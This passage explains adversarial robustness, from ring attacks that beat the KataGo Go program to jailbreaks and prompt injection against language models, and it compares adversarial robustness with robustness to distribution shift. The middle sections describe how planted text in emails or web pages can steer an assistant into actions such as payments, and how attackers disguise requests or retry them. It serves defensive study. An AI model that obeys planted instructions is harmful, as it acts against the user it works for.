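In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, known as a Nash equilibrium. KataGo's training only approximates this. It played only against copies of itself, so it was trained little on positions that those copies rarely created.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, explained in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of its later Go research, that rings of stones are rare in self-play and that what KataGo learns from ordinary fights between groups does not carry over to them well enough. The rings also come in a vast number of varieties, which differ in size, in whether the stones inside can survive, and in how close each group is to capture. An attacker needs to find only one variety that KataGo misjudges.

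Such a gap barely shows up in average results. Suppose rings appeared in one self-play game in 10,000 and KataGo lost every such game. Correcting the fault would raise its win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, so training would only very weakly favour the correction.

FAR.AI's researchers consider the more hopeful possibility that KataGo is vulnerable because it is still incompetent at some things, such as positions that need careful counting, and that a truly intelligent system might have no such weaknesses. They find this plausible but are deeply uncertain. Even if it is true, a developer could not conclude from a system's superhuman performance that it was intelligent enough to be safe from attack, because KataGo was superhuman and still vulnerable.

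### Defences that fail against newly trained attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include a small share of games (0.08%) that started with a ring already forming. This worked against the existing attacker, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 visits.

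*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The first trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. The table shows how often ring attacks succeeded. Most figures come from Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues, and the 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*.

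| Defender | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 97 |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 10,000,000 | 72 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 65,536 | 27 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56 |
| After nine rounds | Final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42 |
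| After nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78 |

KataGo did worse in May 2024 than in December 2023 despite more training on rings, but it faced a different attacker, so the figures don't show that the training made it weaker. Each win rate is only the best that one attacker has achieved so far.

The defences did make attacks require more computation. The new attacker in the nine-round experiment needed less than 5% of the defender's training computation to win 81% of games at 512 visits, but it won only 4% at 4,096 visits. The vision transformer's losses suggest that convolutional networks were not the cause of the weakness.

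Training against rings did not protect KataGo from other tricks either. Against the December 2023 network with 512 visits, one attacker won 91% of games by getting KataGo to give away two stones. KataGo would normally have taken a stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position prevented it. Wu's best guess is that the rule matters so rarely that the network never properly learned when it applies.

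Some other methods look promising but have not solved the problem. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers, which reduced the attack's probability of success from 70.4% to 23.9%. They measured this on 24 existing games, so the result does not show how well the network would resist an attacker trained to beat it. Tseng and colleagues also suggested training against a varied population of opponents. In the two-player experiments in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such methods generally made agents harder to exploit, but a newly trained opponent still learned to beat every one of them more than half the time.

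Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, because defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. Finding the attacks takes more, and in the nine-round experiment it took 18 times as much computation as the defence.

Go should be one of the easier domains to defend. An attacker can make only legal moves, the defender is already superhuman, and playing well doesn't conflict with playing robustly. A general-purpose assistant has none of these advantages. But KataGo learned almost entirely from its own games, whereas a language model learns from a huge variety of human writing and can follow a written warning. The Go results refute the idea that great skill guarantees robustness, but we can't use them to predict how robust a language model will be.

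### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the cost of breadth

A *jailbreak* is a user's attempt to get a model to break its developer's safety rules. In *Explained*, a 2026 Business Standard article, Kumari traces models' vulnerability to jailbreaks to a conflict between training them to follow instructions and training them to refuse harmful ones. Attackers may, for example, disguise a request or build up to it over several exchanges.

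In *prompt injection*, someone other than the user can attack the model by planting instructions in something it will read while working for the user, such as a web page or an email. The model receives the user's request and the planted text as one stream of words, and may follow the planted instructions.

Attackers can usually try more than once, and Kumari notes that a prompt that fails the first time may work when somebody repeats or modifies it. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$ and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

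$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker may succeed sooner by learning from each failure, or may never succeed because they keep repeating an idea that doesn't work. A developer who notices hundreds of suspicious requests can also block the account.

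A generalist system gives attackers more places to try. Suppose an assistant reads text from 20 outside sources and resists planted instructions from each one 99% of the time. If an attacker can plant instructions in all 20, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, there is an 18% chance that at least one works. Developers also have to test image and sound inputs if the system accepts them.

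Tools increase the possible damage too. A malicious email might cause an assistant that only summarises emails to produce a misleading summary. If the assistant can also make payments, the same email could cost the user money. Every source of untrusted text can combine with every tool that acts on the world, so going from five of each to ten of each raises the number of combinations to secure from 25 to 100.

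### Model size and adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether larger language models resist attack better. They used two families of models, from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. The attacks added a short string of text to each input. An attack counted as successful only if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so a small model's ordinary mistakes did not count.

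Among models without safety training, larger ones resisted attack better on some tasks but not others. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest in the same family. On spam, the attack worked better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no clear difference.

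On one task, refusing harmful requests, larger models were consistently more robust. These models had already received safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that the larger ones had learned more from it. Their experiments with adversarial training support this. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, and they often coped better with a kind of attack they had not trained on. But they needed more computation to process each example, so smaller models gained more robustness from the same amount of computation.

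Attackers' success rate also rose smoothly as they used more computation. At every model size in the study, it rose when attacker and defender both doubled their computation. This could happen if, for example, the computation needed for a successful attack grew in proportion to the square root of the computation used for defence. A defender who used 100 times as much computation would then increase the computation needed for an attack by only a factor of 10.

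The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think that sufficiently large models might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. They are extrapolating from models far smaller than today's largest. The comparison also leaves out how often each side has to use that compute. A developer trains a model once and protects every later use of it, while the attacks in the study had to start again for each input. In Go, by contrast, the attacker trained once and could win repeatedly.

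### More time to reason

Developers can also let a model do more reasoning before it answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models. More reasoning made the models more robust to a variety of attacks. In many cases the share of successful attacks fell towards zero, though there were important exceptions. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks or told them which attack to expect, so this is some of the best evidence for Rish's view.

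*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models could benefit from more reasoning too. But when the intermediate reasoning was accessible, more of it consistently made the models less robust. A longer chain of reasoning has more places where something harmful, such as a secret, can appear. Hiding the reasoning from users would prevent this kind of leak, but a step that calls a tool can do harm even if nobody reads it.

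Extra reasoning also seems to help most when a model is already fairly robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that the benefit depends on how closely the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. In its experiments, extra reasoning helped more as the researchers made the underlying model more robust, and differences in model size did not explain the pattern. This suggests that developers should use extra reasoning alongside adversarial training rather than in place of it.

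KataGo's search plays a similar role to reasoning, and it shows how much computation this defence can require. Raising the search from 4,096 visits to ten million, about 2,400 times as much computation, reduced the original attacker's win rate only from 97% to 72%.

### Filters and limits on tools

A developer can also put safeguards around the model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, check users' prompts and the model's answers for restricted content. According to Kumari, Anthropic reported that in tests with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

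That is a large improvement, but 4.4% is the share of a particular set of prompts that succeeded, not the probability that a determined attacker will eventually get an answer. Someone who tried ten prompts drawn at random from the set would have about a 36% chance of finding at least one that worked, and someone who already knew which prompts worked could just use those. The figure also cannot be compared directly with those of Howe and colleagues, who counted changed answers to classification questions, or with a win rate in Go.

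Attackers can also adapt to a filter. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an automated test for prompt injection that rewrites its attacks until some get past the defence. The paper points out that training a detector on these attacks would not be a lasting fix, because the test could run again against the improved detector. The most robust defences in the paper's experiments restricted the sources of the information a model passes to its tools, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. For example, a payment assistant might accept account numbers only from the user's own address book. An email with planted instructions could still confuse the assistant, but it could not supply a new account to pay.

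Kumari reports that OpenAI is developing another safeguard that monitors a model's internal activity while it writes and can interrupt an answer or block the use of a tool. Microsoft recommends assuming that attackers will sometimes manipulate the model, and therefore limiting its access to data and requiring human approval for sensitive actions. These limits protect the user even when the model fails, but they also make the system less general. For example, an assistant that can pay only known accounts must ask before paying a new plumber.

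### Do attackers or defenders gain more from scale?

More capable models help defenders because they learn more from each example of an attack and can use extra reasoning to check a suspicious request. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can also watch how people attack it and update it in response. Tseng and colleagues suggest a similar approach for Go, in which the defender keeps learning while attackers look for weaknesses.

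Attackers can also use capable models to write and test attacks, and they can use more computation on each target. A model's new abilities may create new ways to attack it. For example, a model can obey a coded message only if it can read it. Howe and colleagues cite research in which attacks that fill a long prompt with examples often worked better on larger models that could read more text. Attacks can also transfer to systems that the attacker has never practised on, as they do between image classifiers. Wang and colleagues' attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program.

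For now, the evidence supports a modest version of Rish's claim. Greater capability gives developers a better starting point, but they still have to make the systems robust, and attackers can often undo part of that robustness. These studies don't show that the attackers' advantage is permanent. Most of the language-model experiments used models that are now old, and none measured a full contest between a current system and a well-funded attacker.

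### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A success rate treats a jailbreak that produces a rude joke in the same way as one that produces working malware. In 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of a framework for ranking successful jailbreaks by the risk they pose. It covers attempts to get past a model's cybersecurity safeguards. Kumari lists its four factors:

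- *Capability gain*: what the jailbreak lets someone do that the safeguards would have prevented.
- *Capability scope*: how broad or powerful that ability is.
- *Ease of deployment*: how easily someone can use the jailbreak in practice.
- *Ease of discovery*: how easily others can find and reproduce it.

A jailbreak that helps with one minor task but that anyone can copy from a forum would score high on the last two factors. One that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills but takes an expert weeks to reproduce would score high on the first two. Separating the scores helps a developer see whether a jailbreak is urgent because it is powerful or because it is about to spread. The scores can also change quickly, since publishing the second jailbreak would make it much easier to find.

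The Forum invited comments on the framework until 21 December 2026 and plans to test it on different jailbreaks. The framework rates known jailbreaks, so developers can use it to decide what to fix first, but not to work out how many remain undiscovered. The Forum's members will also be rating weaknesses in their own products, so the ratings will be more credible if outside researchers can reproduce them.

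The framework also shows why a falling attack success rate does not always mean less risk. Suppose attacks succeed half as often against a new model as against its predecessor, but each success causes ten times as much damage. If attackers try equally often, the expected damage is five times as high.

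## Does robustness to attack bring robustness to new environments, or the reverse?

Training for new environments and training against attacks both aim to lower a worst-case risk, but over different sets of distributions. If the sets overlapped enough, solving one problem would help solve the other. Theory supports this for small changes to the input. For larger changes the evidence is mixed, and adversarial training sometimes makes a system depend more on spurious features.

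### Distributions a short distance away

The theory measures shifts with the Wasserstein distance. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner. Pair each slide from the old scanner with one from the new, choosing the pairs so that their members are as similar as possible. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the square root of the average squared difference within the pairs:

$$W_2(P,Q) = \Big(\min_{\text{pairings}}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|u-v\|^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

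Here $u$ and $v$ are the two members of a pair. The $\infty$-Wasserstein distance, $W_\infty$, is the largest difference within any pair, under the pairing that minimises that largest difference.

If the new scanner changes every slide by 2 units, neither distance can exceed 2. Suppose instead that a faulty scanner changes one slide in 100 by 20 units and leaves the rest unchanged. If the slides are too different for any other pairing to be closer, $W_\infty$ is 20, but $W_2$ is $\sqrt{0.01 \times 20^2} = 2$.

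An attacker who can change each input by at most $r$ can produce only distributions within a $W_\infty$ distance of $r$. The converse is also true, because moving each original input by $r$ or less is enough to produce any distribution within that distance. If inputs keep their labels when they move, two worst-case risks are therefore equal:

$$\max_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le r}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

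Adversarial training tries to minimise the right-hand side. A system with low risk under attack must also have low risk under any natural shift of the same size, such as faint sensor noise.

In 2017 Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi developed a version for $W_2$. Their attacker has no fixed limit but pays a penalty of $\gamma$ times the squared size of each change. If $W_2(P,Q)^2$ is at most $\rho$, then

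$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\max_{x'}\big(\ell(f(x'),y) - \gamma\|x'-x\|^2\big)\Big] + \gamma\rho$$

This holds because the loss on a moved input is at most the penalised maximum plus the penalty for that move. With a penalised loss of 0.3, a $\gamma$ of 2 and a $\rho$ of 0.05, the expected loss on the new distribution is at most $0.3 + 2 \times 0.05 = 0.4$. In *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) object that the method can need an impractically large penalty, and that its guarantee for a finite training set weakens as models grow.

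Yi and colleagues prove a bound that does not depend on the model's size. Suppose that changing each training input by up to $2r$ changes the model's loss by at most $\varepsilon$ on average. Then, with probability at least $1-\theta$, the worst-case risk over all distributions within a $W_\infty$ distance of $r$ exceeds the average training loss by at most

$$\varepsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{\,2D/r^2+1}\log 2 + 2\log(1/\theta)}{n}}$$

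where $M$ is the largest possible loss, $d$ the number of values in an input, $D$ the largest total difference between two inputs and $n$ the number of training examples. The radius is $2r$ rather than $r$ because a shifted input may lie up to $r$ from an ordinary input, which may itself lie up to $r$ from the nearest training example.

For photographs, the second term is enormous. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and with pixel values from 0 to 1, an all-black and an all-white image differ by 3,072 in total. With the usual attack limit of $8/255$, the exponent is about 6.2 million. The number of training images needed to bring the second term below $M$ would have more than 23 million digits, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The theorem gives a reason to expect robust models to do well on nearby distributions, but it gives no usable guarantee for real images.

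Yi and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and fog. At the highest severity, average accuracy was 57.8% after ordinary training and 73.8% after adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ limit on the perturbations. Adversarial training raised accuracy under random noise from 34.8% to 80.2%, but lowered it from 67.0% to 41.0% in fog and from 36.8% to 16.1% on low-contrast images, so its effect varied even among artificial corruptions.

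They found smaller gains with BERT, an early language model. When it was trained on short film reviews by critics and tested on long reviews by ordinary viewers, adversarial training raised its accuracy from 90.1% to 91.5%. When it was trained on sentences from telephone calls and tested on sentences from letters, adversarial training raised its accuracy from 82.5% to 84.1%. The results were mixed when the task was to judge how similar two sentences were. The attacks changed the lists of numbers that BERT uses to represent words, and most such changes don't correspond to any text a person could type. The results therefore show that adversarial training can help with new kinds of text, but they don't show that it would stop an attacker who has to use words.

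### Why most natural shifts are further away

Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds become meaningless for large shifts. Their example is ImageNet-R, a collection of cartoons, paintings and other renditions of the things in ImageNet's photographs. Most pixels differ between a photograph and a cartoon, so the distance between the two distributions is large.

Changes of background have the same problem. Suppose a dog fills half of a CIFAR-10 image, and the background changes from dark forest to snow, which raises each background value by 0.6. The usual $\ell_\infty$ limit is about 0.03, so the change is 19 times too large. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the image has moved by

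$$0.6 \times \sqrt{1{,}536} \approx 23.5$$

and the usual limit is 0.5, so the change is 47 times too large. A person would still see the same dog.

Raising the limit to 0.6 would not solve this, because an attacker who can change every value by 0.5 can turn any photograph into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label better than by guessing. The Wasserstein distance gives equal weight to equally large changes to the dog and to the snow in the background, but a useful set of natural shifts would include large changes to the background and only small ones to the dog. Defining such a set requires some knowledge of which features matter.

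### How training against attacks can favour spurious features

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can do harm outside the set, rather than simply having no effect, because a system that spreads its reliance over many features, including spurious ones, is harder to attack.

They start with linear regression. The answer $y$ is a weighted sum of core features plus noise, and the model predicts it with its own weights $\theta$. If the model's error before the attack is $e$, an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can raise the squared error to $(|e| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q)^2$. When the features and the noise follow normal distributions, and the error has a standard deviation of $\sigma_\theta$, the average is

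$$L(\theta) = \sigma_\theta^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\,\sigma_\theta\,\|\theta\|_q + \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$$

Ordinary training lowers only the first term. Adversarial training also lowers $\|\theta\|_q$, a measure of the size of the weights that depends on the attacker's limit:

- For an $\ell_2$ limit, it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
- For an $\ell_\infty$ limit, it is the sum of their absolute values.
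- For an $\ell_1$ limit, it is the largest absolute value.

The effect appears with just two features. Let the core feature $x_1$ equal the answer and have variance 1, and let the spurious feature $x_2$ always equal $x_1$ in training. A model with weights $(a,\,1-a)$ then makes no training errors for any $a$. With $\sigma_\theta = 0$, its loss under attack is $\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$.

Suppose an attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. If the model uses only the core feature ($a=1$), the attacker puts the whole budget into that feature and moves the prediction by 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. If the model uses both features equally ($a=0.5$), the strongest attack moves each feature by about 0.35. This moves the prediction by about 0.35, for a squared error of 0.125. Among the weights that fit the training data perfectly, $a=0.5$ gives the smallest error under this attack.

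An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can move both features by 0.5 at once, so the squared error under attack is 0.25 for every $a$ from 0 to 1, and minimising it does not favour either feature.

Now suppose the system enters an environment where the two features are independent, each still with a variance of 1. The model's error becomes $(1-a)(x_1 - x_2)$, and its expected squared error is

$$2(1-a)^2$$

This is zero for the model that uses only the core feature and 0.5 for the one that uses both. The second model is therefore better by 0.125 under attack but worse by 0.5 after the shift.

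Ordinary training is no better in this example, because its loss does not depend on $a$. If it started with both weights at zero and adjusted them gradually, it would also reach $a=0.5$, since identical features receive identical updates. The comparison is fairer when the correlation is imperfect. With a correlation of 0.9, ordinary training has a unique solution that gives the spurious feature no weight. Minimising the formula for the same $\ell_2$ attacker gives weights of about 0.77 and 0.19, the second on the spurious feature, and an expected squared error of about 0.09 once the features become independent. For the $\ell_\infty$ attacker, the best weights are still 1 and 0.

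An $\ell_\infty$ limit can also favour the spurious feature if it has a larger scale. Suppose the spurious feature $x_2$ always equals three times the core feature $x_1$ in training. A model can then predict the answer as $x_2/3$, and an attacker who moves $x_2$ by 0.5 moves the prediction by only 0.17. Adversarial training would produce a model that uses this rule and ignores $x_1$. If $x_2$ later became independent of the answer but kept the same variance, the expected squared error would be 2.

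### Twenty models and their backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 image classifiers adversarially trained on ImageNet. These covered two network sizes, two norms for limiting the perturbations ($\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$), and five maximum perturbation sizes for each norm. The researchers compared them with ordinarily trained classifiers on five datasets, mainly to measure how much the models relied on image backgrounds.

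ImageNet-9 includes images made by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In one version, the background comes from another image of the same class, so it is still a clue to the right answer. In the other, it comes from a random class. The accuracy gap between the two versions shows how much a model relies on backgrounds. The gap was larger than the ordinary models' for nine of the ten models with $\ell_2$ training and five of the ten with $\ell_\infty$ training. One ResNet50 with $\ell_2$ training lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet50.

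The pattern was similar on the bird dataset that Sagawa and colleagues used for group DRO, in which most waterbirds appear against water. When the birds were put on the wrong background, all ten $\ell_2$ models and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models lost more accuracy than the ordinary model did.

Moayeri and colleagues added noise to either the important part of an image or the rest in two further datasets, RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M, and compared the losses in accuracy. After $\ell_2$ training, models were relatively less sensitive to the important part on both datasets. After $\ell_\infty$ training, this happened only on RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes. They suggest that RIVAL10's backgrounds differ more between classes, so an attacker needs larger changes to make one look like another. This would fit the result about scale, but they did not measure scale directly.

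The fifth dataset, ObjectNet, contains household objects that people photographed in their own homes, from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on ObjectNet by a larger proportion than on ordinary ImageNet images. On ImageNet-C, where noise and blur affect the object and the background alike, it reduced accuracy by about the same proportion as on ordinary images. These results support the explanation that adversarial training does most harm when a shift breaks a spurious correlation. However, ObjectNet changes the viewpoint as well as the background, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar angles.

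In a final experiment, Moayeri and colleagues made models harder to attack by adding a spurious feature to the images. They gave most images from five CIFAR-10 classes a slight red tint and most images from the other five a slight green one. The stronger the correlation between tint and class was in training, the more accurate the models were under attack, as long as the test images had the same correlation. Accuracy rose up to four times as much under attack as it did without an attack.

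This need not contradict Ilyas and colleagues, who traced much of the vulnerability to fragile features, because whether a feature is fragile is separate from whether it is spurious. A grass background is spurious but sturdy, because an attacker has to change many pixels by a large amount to turn grass into water. The fine texture of an animal's fur may be a core feature and still be fragile. Adversarial training discourages a model from using fragile features, but it does not help the model identify which sturdy features will still predict the label in a new environment.

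### Measuring both properties on the same models

Liu, Dong and colleagues ran a larger comparison, ARES-Bench, which tested 55 ImageNet models under attack and on seven datasets of shifted images (*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, 2023). The table gives the percentage accuracy of one large network, ConvNeXt-L, after three kinds of training. "Broad pre-training" means the network first learned from about 14 million images in some 21,000 classes.

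| Test images | Ordinary training | Broad pre-training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 84.3 | 86.6 | 78.1 |
| Household objects (ObjectNet) | 27.1 | 30.6 | 17.7 |
| Photographs chosen for difficulty (ImageNet-A) | 41.3 | 59.8 | 14.1 |
| Unusual viewpoints (ImageNet-V) | 22.0 | 27.3 | 12.8 |
| Art and cartoons (ImageNet-R) | 53.5 | 64.2 | 59.4 |
| Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 40.1 | 49.9 | 45.1 |

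After adversarial training, the network correctly classified 60.1% of images when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4 out of 255. The training also improved accuracy on art, cartoons and sketches, but reduced it on the other shifted photographs. Liu and colleagues say this is because adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape. A cartoon of a dog keeps the dog's outline, but an outline is less helpful for recognising a chair photographed from below.

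Adversarial training helped on ImageNet-R even though Yi and colleagues had given that dataset as an example of a shift too large for their bounds. It presumably helped by changing which features the network used. The Wasserstein distance is therefore a poor guide to where adversarial training will help in practice, because the learned features may stay useful under a distant shift but not under a smaller one.

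The studies also disagree about corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, Yi and colleagues found that adversarial training raised a ResNet34's average accuracy from 15.0% to 36.3%. Liu and colleagues found that it lowered a ResNet50's score from 23.3 to 15.3 on a scale that measures improvement over AlexNet. The strength of the training may explain much of this disagreement. The ResNet34 lost less than half a point of accuracy on ordinary images, whereas the ResNet50 lost almost ten. Yi and colleagues also found that accuracy on CIFAR-10-C first rose and then fell as they increased the size of the attacks used in training. Training with small attacks may therefore help with corruptions even if training with large ones does not.

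The effect of adversarial training also depends on the type of network. ViT-B, a vision transformer, did better with adversarial training, averaging 39.1% over ten datasets compared with 35.8% without it. Three of the ten datasets were unshifted. Liu and colleagues suggest that such transformers have weak inductive biases and benefit from attacked images as extra training data.

The RobustBench results are more favourable. Croce and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 models from their leaderboard on CIFAR-10-C, on a newly collected test set and on similar images from another source. Models with higher accuracy under attack tended to have higher ordinary accuracy on all three, and they report that Taori and colleagues' results for ImageNet models broadly agree. This correlation does not show that resisting attacks caused the higher accuracy, because the better models on the leaderboard often have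 larger networks or more training data, which could improve both scores. Moayeri and colleagues compared models with the same network and training images, so their results are better evidence about the effect of adversarial training.

Croce and colleagues also attacked the shifted images and found that models that were more robust on the original CIFAR-10 images were more robust on the shifted ones. A developer can therefore expect the better of two defences to stay better after a modest shift, although its robust accuracy may fall. The finding covers only small photographs of the same ten classes, so it provides little evidence about whether a defence would work on a new task.

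A system also benefits from recognising when an input is unfamiliar, so that it can decline or ask for help. One simple method is to treat low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity. Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models on images of street-number digits, textures and objects from other classes. After $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training, the models' confidence was a worse guide to which images were unfamiliar. Most of these models were also underconfident on familiar images, which may make the two kinds of image harder to tell apart. Models with $\ell_2$ training did about as well as ordinary ones, and one that was also trained to be unsure about unfamiliar images did better. Developers who want this ability therefore have to train for it separately.

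### Attacks that stay within realistic data

The conflict is smaller if the attacker can make only realistic changes. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* distinguishes ordinary attacks, which may change any pixel, from attacks that stay on the *data manifold*, the set of images that the real process could produce. For handwritten digits, an ordinary attack might add faint background specks that no pen would leave. An attack that stays on the manifold might remove the tail of an 8 or thicken its strokes.

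The paper tests this on a synthetic dataset whose manifold is known exactly. A program draws the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, then moves, slants, resizes and rotates them. An attack that stays on the manifold searches over these transformations without changing the letter or the font. To measure how far ordinary attacks depart from the manifold, the researchers looked for the image on the manifold closest to each attacked image. It was almost always the original, so the attack had moved the image almost directly away from the manifold.

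They then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew and ordinary test errors became rarer, attacks on the manifold also succeeded less often. Ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before, except on networks that had undergone adversarial training. This makes sense because a realistic image that fools the network is a test error that the attacker has searched for, and more data makes such errors rarer. The network learns little from extra realistic images about the specks added by ordinary attacks, since those specks never occur in them.

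Training against realistic attacks improved accuracy on ordinary test images, especially when training images were few. For handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, where nobody knows the exact manifold, the researchers let the attacker choose how to move, slant, resize and rotate each image, which worked better than applying the same kinds of changes at random. Training against ordinary attacks made learning harder, and on the synthetic letters it needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the same accuracy.

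These tests used new images from the same distribution, so they do not directly measure performance in a new environment. They do suggest how developers could use adversarial training to prepare a model for one. If a drone must fly in fog and at dusk, the developer can let the attacker choose the fog's density and the sun's angle. The drone then learns from the conditions it handles worst, instead of from imperceptible changes to the image. The developer still has to know which conditions to include, and a drone trained this way might remain vulnerable to the imperceptible changes.

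### Are models trained for new environments harder to attack?

The two-feature example gives a reason to doubt this direction too. A perfectly invariant model uses only the core feature, so its squared error under the $\ell_2$ attack is 0.25, twice that of the model that also uses the spurious one. Removing a spurious feature that is hard for an attacker to change can therefore make a system easier to attack, though removing one that is easy to change should make it harder.

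Broad pre-training is the best-tested way to improve accuracy on shifted images, and it improved the network's results in every row of the table above. Its effect on resistance to attack was inconsistent. In Liu and colleagues' tests, pre-training on the larger image collection made the ViT networks more robust but made the Swin networks, another type of transformer, less robust. They also tested two methods that learn from unlabelled images, and one increased robustness while the other reduced it. All these models were still far less robust than adversarially trained ones, so the differences would matter little against a determined attacker.

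In two tests, starting adversarial training from a pre-trained network did little or nothing to improve accuracy under attack. For a Swin network, pre-training on the larger collection sped up adversarial training but barely changed the final accuracy under attack, at 57.4% compared with 57.3%. A ViT network that started from the part of CLIP that processes images scored 42.8% under attack, compared with 49.7% for one trained from scratch, and its ordinary accuracy was also lower. CLIP's unusual robustness to natural shifts did not carry over to attacks, though the experiment used the image network without the text network it had been trained with, which may have removed part of its advantage.

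Yi and colleagues found more encouraging evidence in language models. They made tiny changes to the numbers that represent each word and measured how much the model's internal representation of the text changed. It changed less in BERT than in an untrained network of the same design, and even less in RoBERTa, which was trained on more text for longer. They suggest that this stability helps explain why such models cope well with new kinds of text. But this is only indirect evidence of robustness, because the experiment did not count how many answers an attacker could change.

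None of these tests covered models trained with invariant risk minimisation or group DRO. The evidence therefore concerns how broad data affects resistance to attack, and the effect of deliberately removing spurious features is less certain.

### Training for both goals

Xin and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches by changing what the attacker controls. For small budgets, ordinary adversarial training is roughly equivalent to adding this penalty to the training loss:

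$$\varepsilon\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y)\big\|$$

The penalty is large if small changes to individual images would raise the loss. Invariant risk minimisation also penalises a gradient, but averages it over a whole environment before measuring its size. Xin and colleagues apply the same idea to attacks. In their *domain-wise adversarial training*, the attacker must choose a single perturbation for all the images from an environment, and the penalty becomes

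$$\varepsilon\;\big\|\,\mathbb{E}\,\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y)\big\|$$

for each environment. Suppose that brightening a certain pixel raises the loss on one image by 1 unit and lowers it on another by 1. The first penalty counts both effects, while in the second they cancel out. If brightening the pixel raises the loss on both images, the effects add up. The method therefore targets patterns that many images in an environment share. Photographs taken on grass share a green background but show animals in different positions, so a shared perturbation should mostly disturb the grass.

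Each round of training works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images from one environment.
2. Adjust that environment's perturbation by one step to increase the average loss on the batch.
3. Shrink the perturbation if it exceeds the size limit.
4. Add it to every image in the batch and train the network on the results.
5. Repeat for the other environments.

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of this method and four others in new environments. The penalty method is from Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi. The coloured-digit figures are averages over three test environments.

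| Method | Coloured digits | Objects in new contexts | Photographs, art and sketches | Wildlife cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.5 | 72.1 | 81.5 | 42.6 |
| IRM | 70.2 | 73.3 | 81.1 | 42.0 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 57.9 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 42.6 |
| Penalty method | 57.9 | 68.2 | 80.4 | 26.1 |
| Domain-wise adversarial training | 68.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 | 42.7 |

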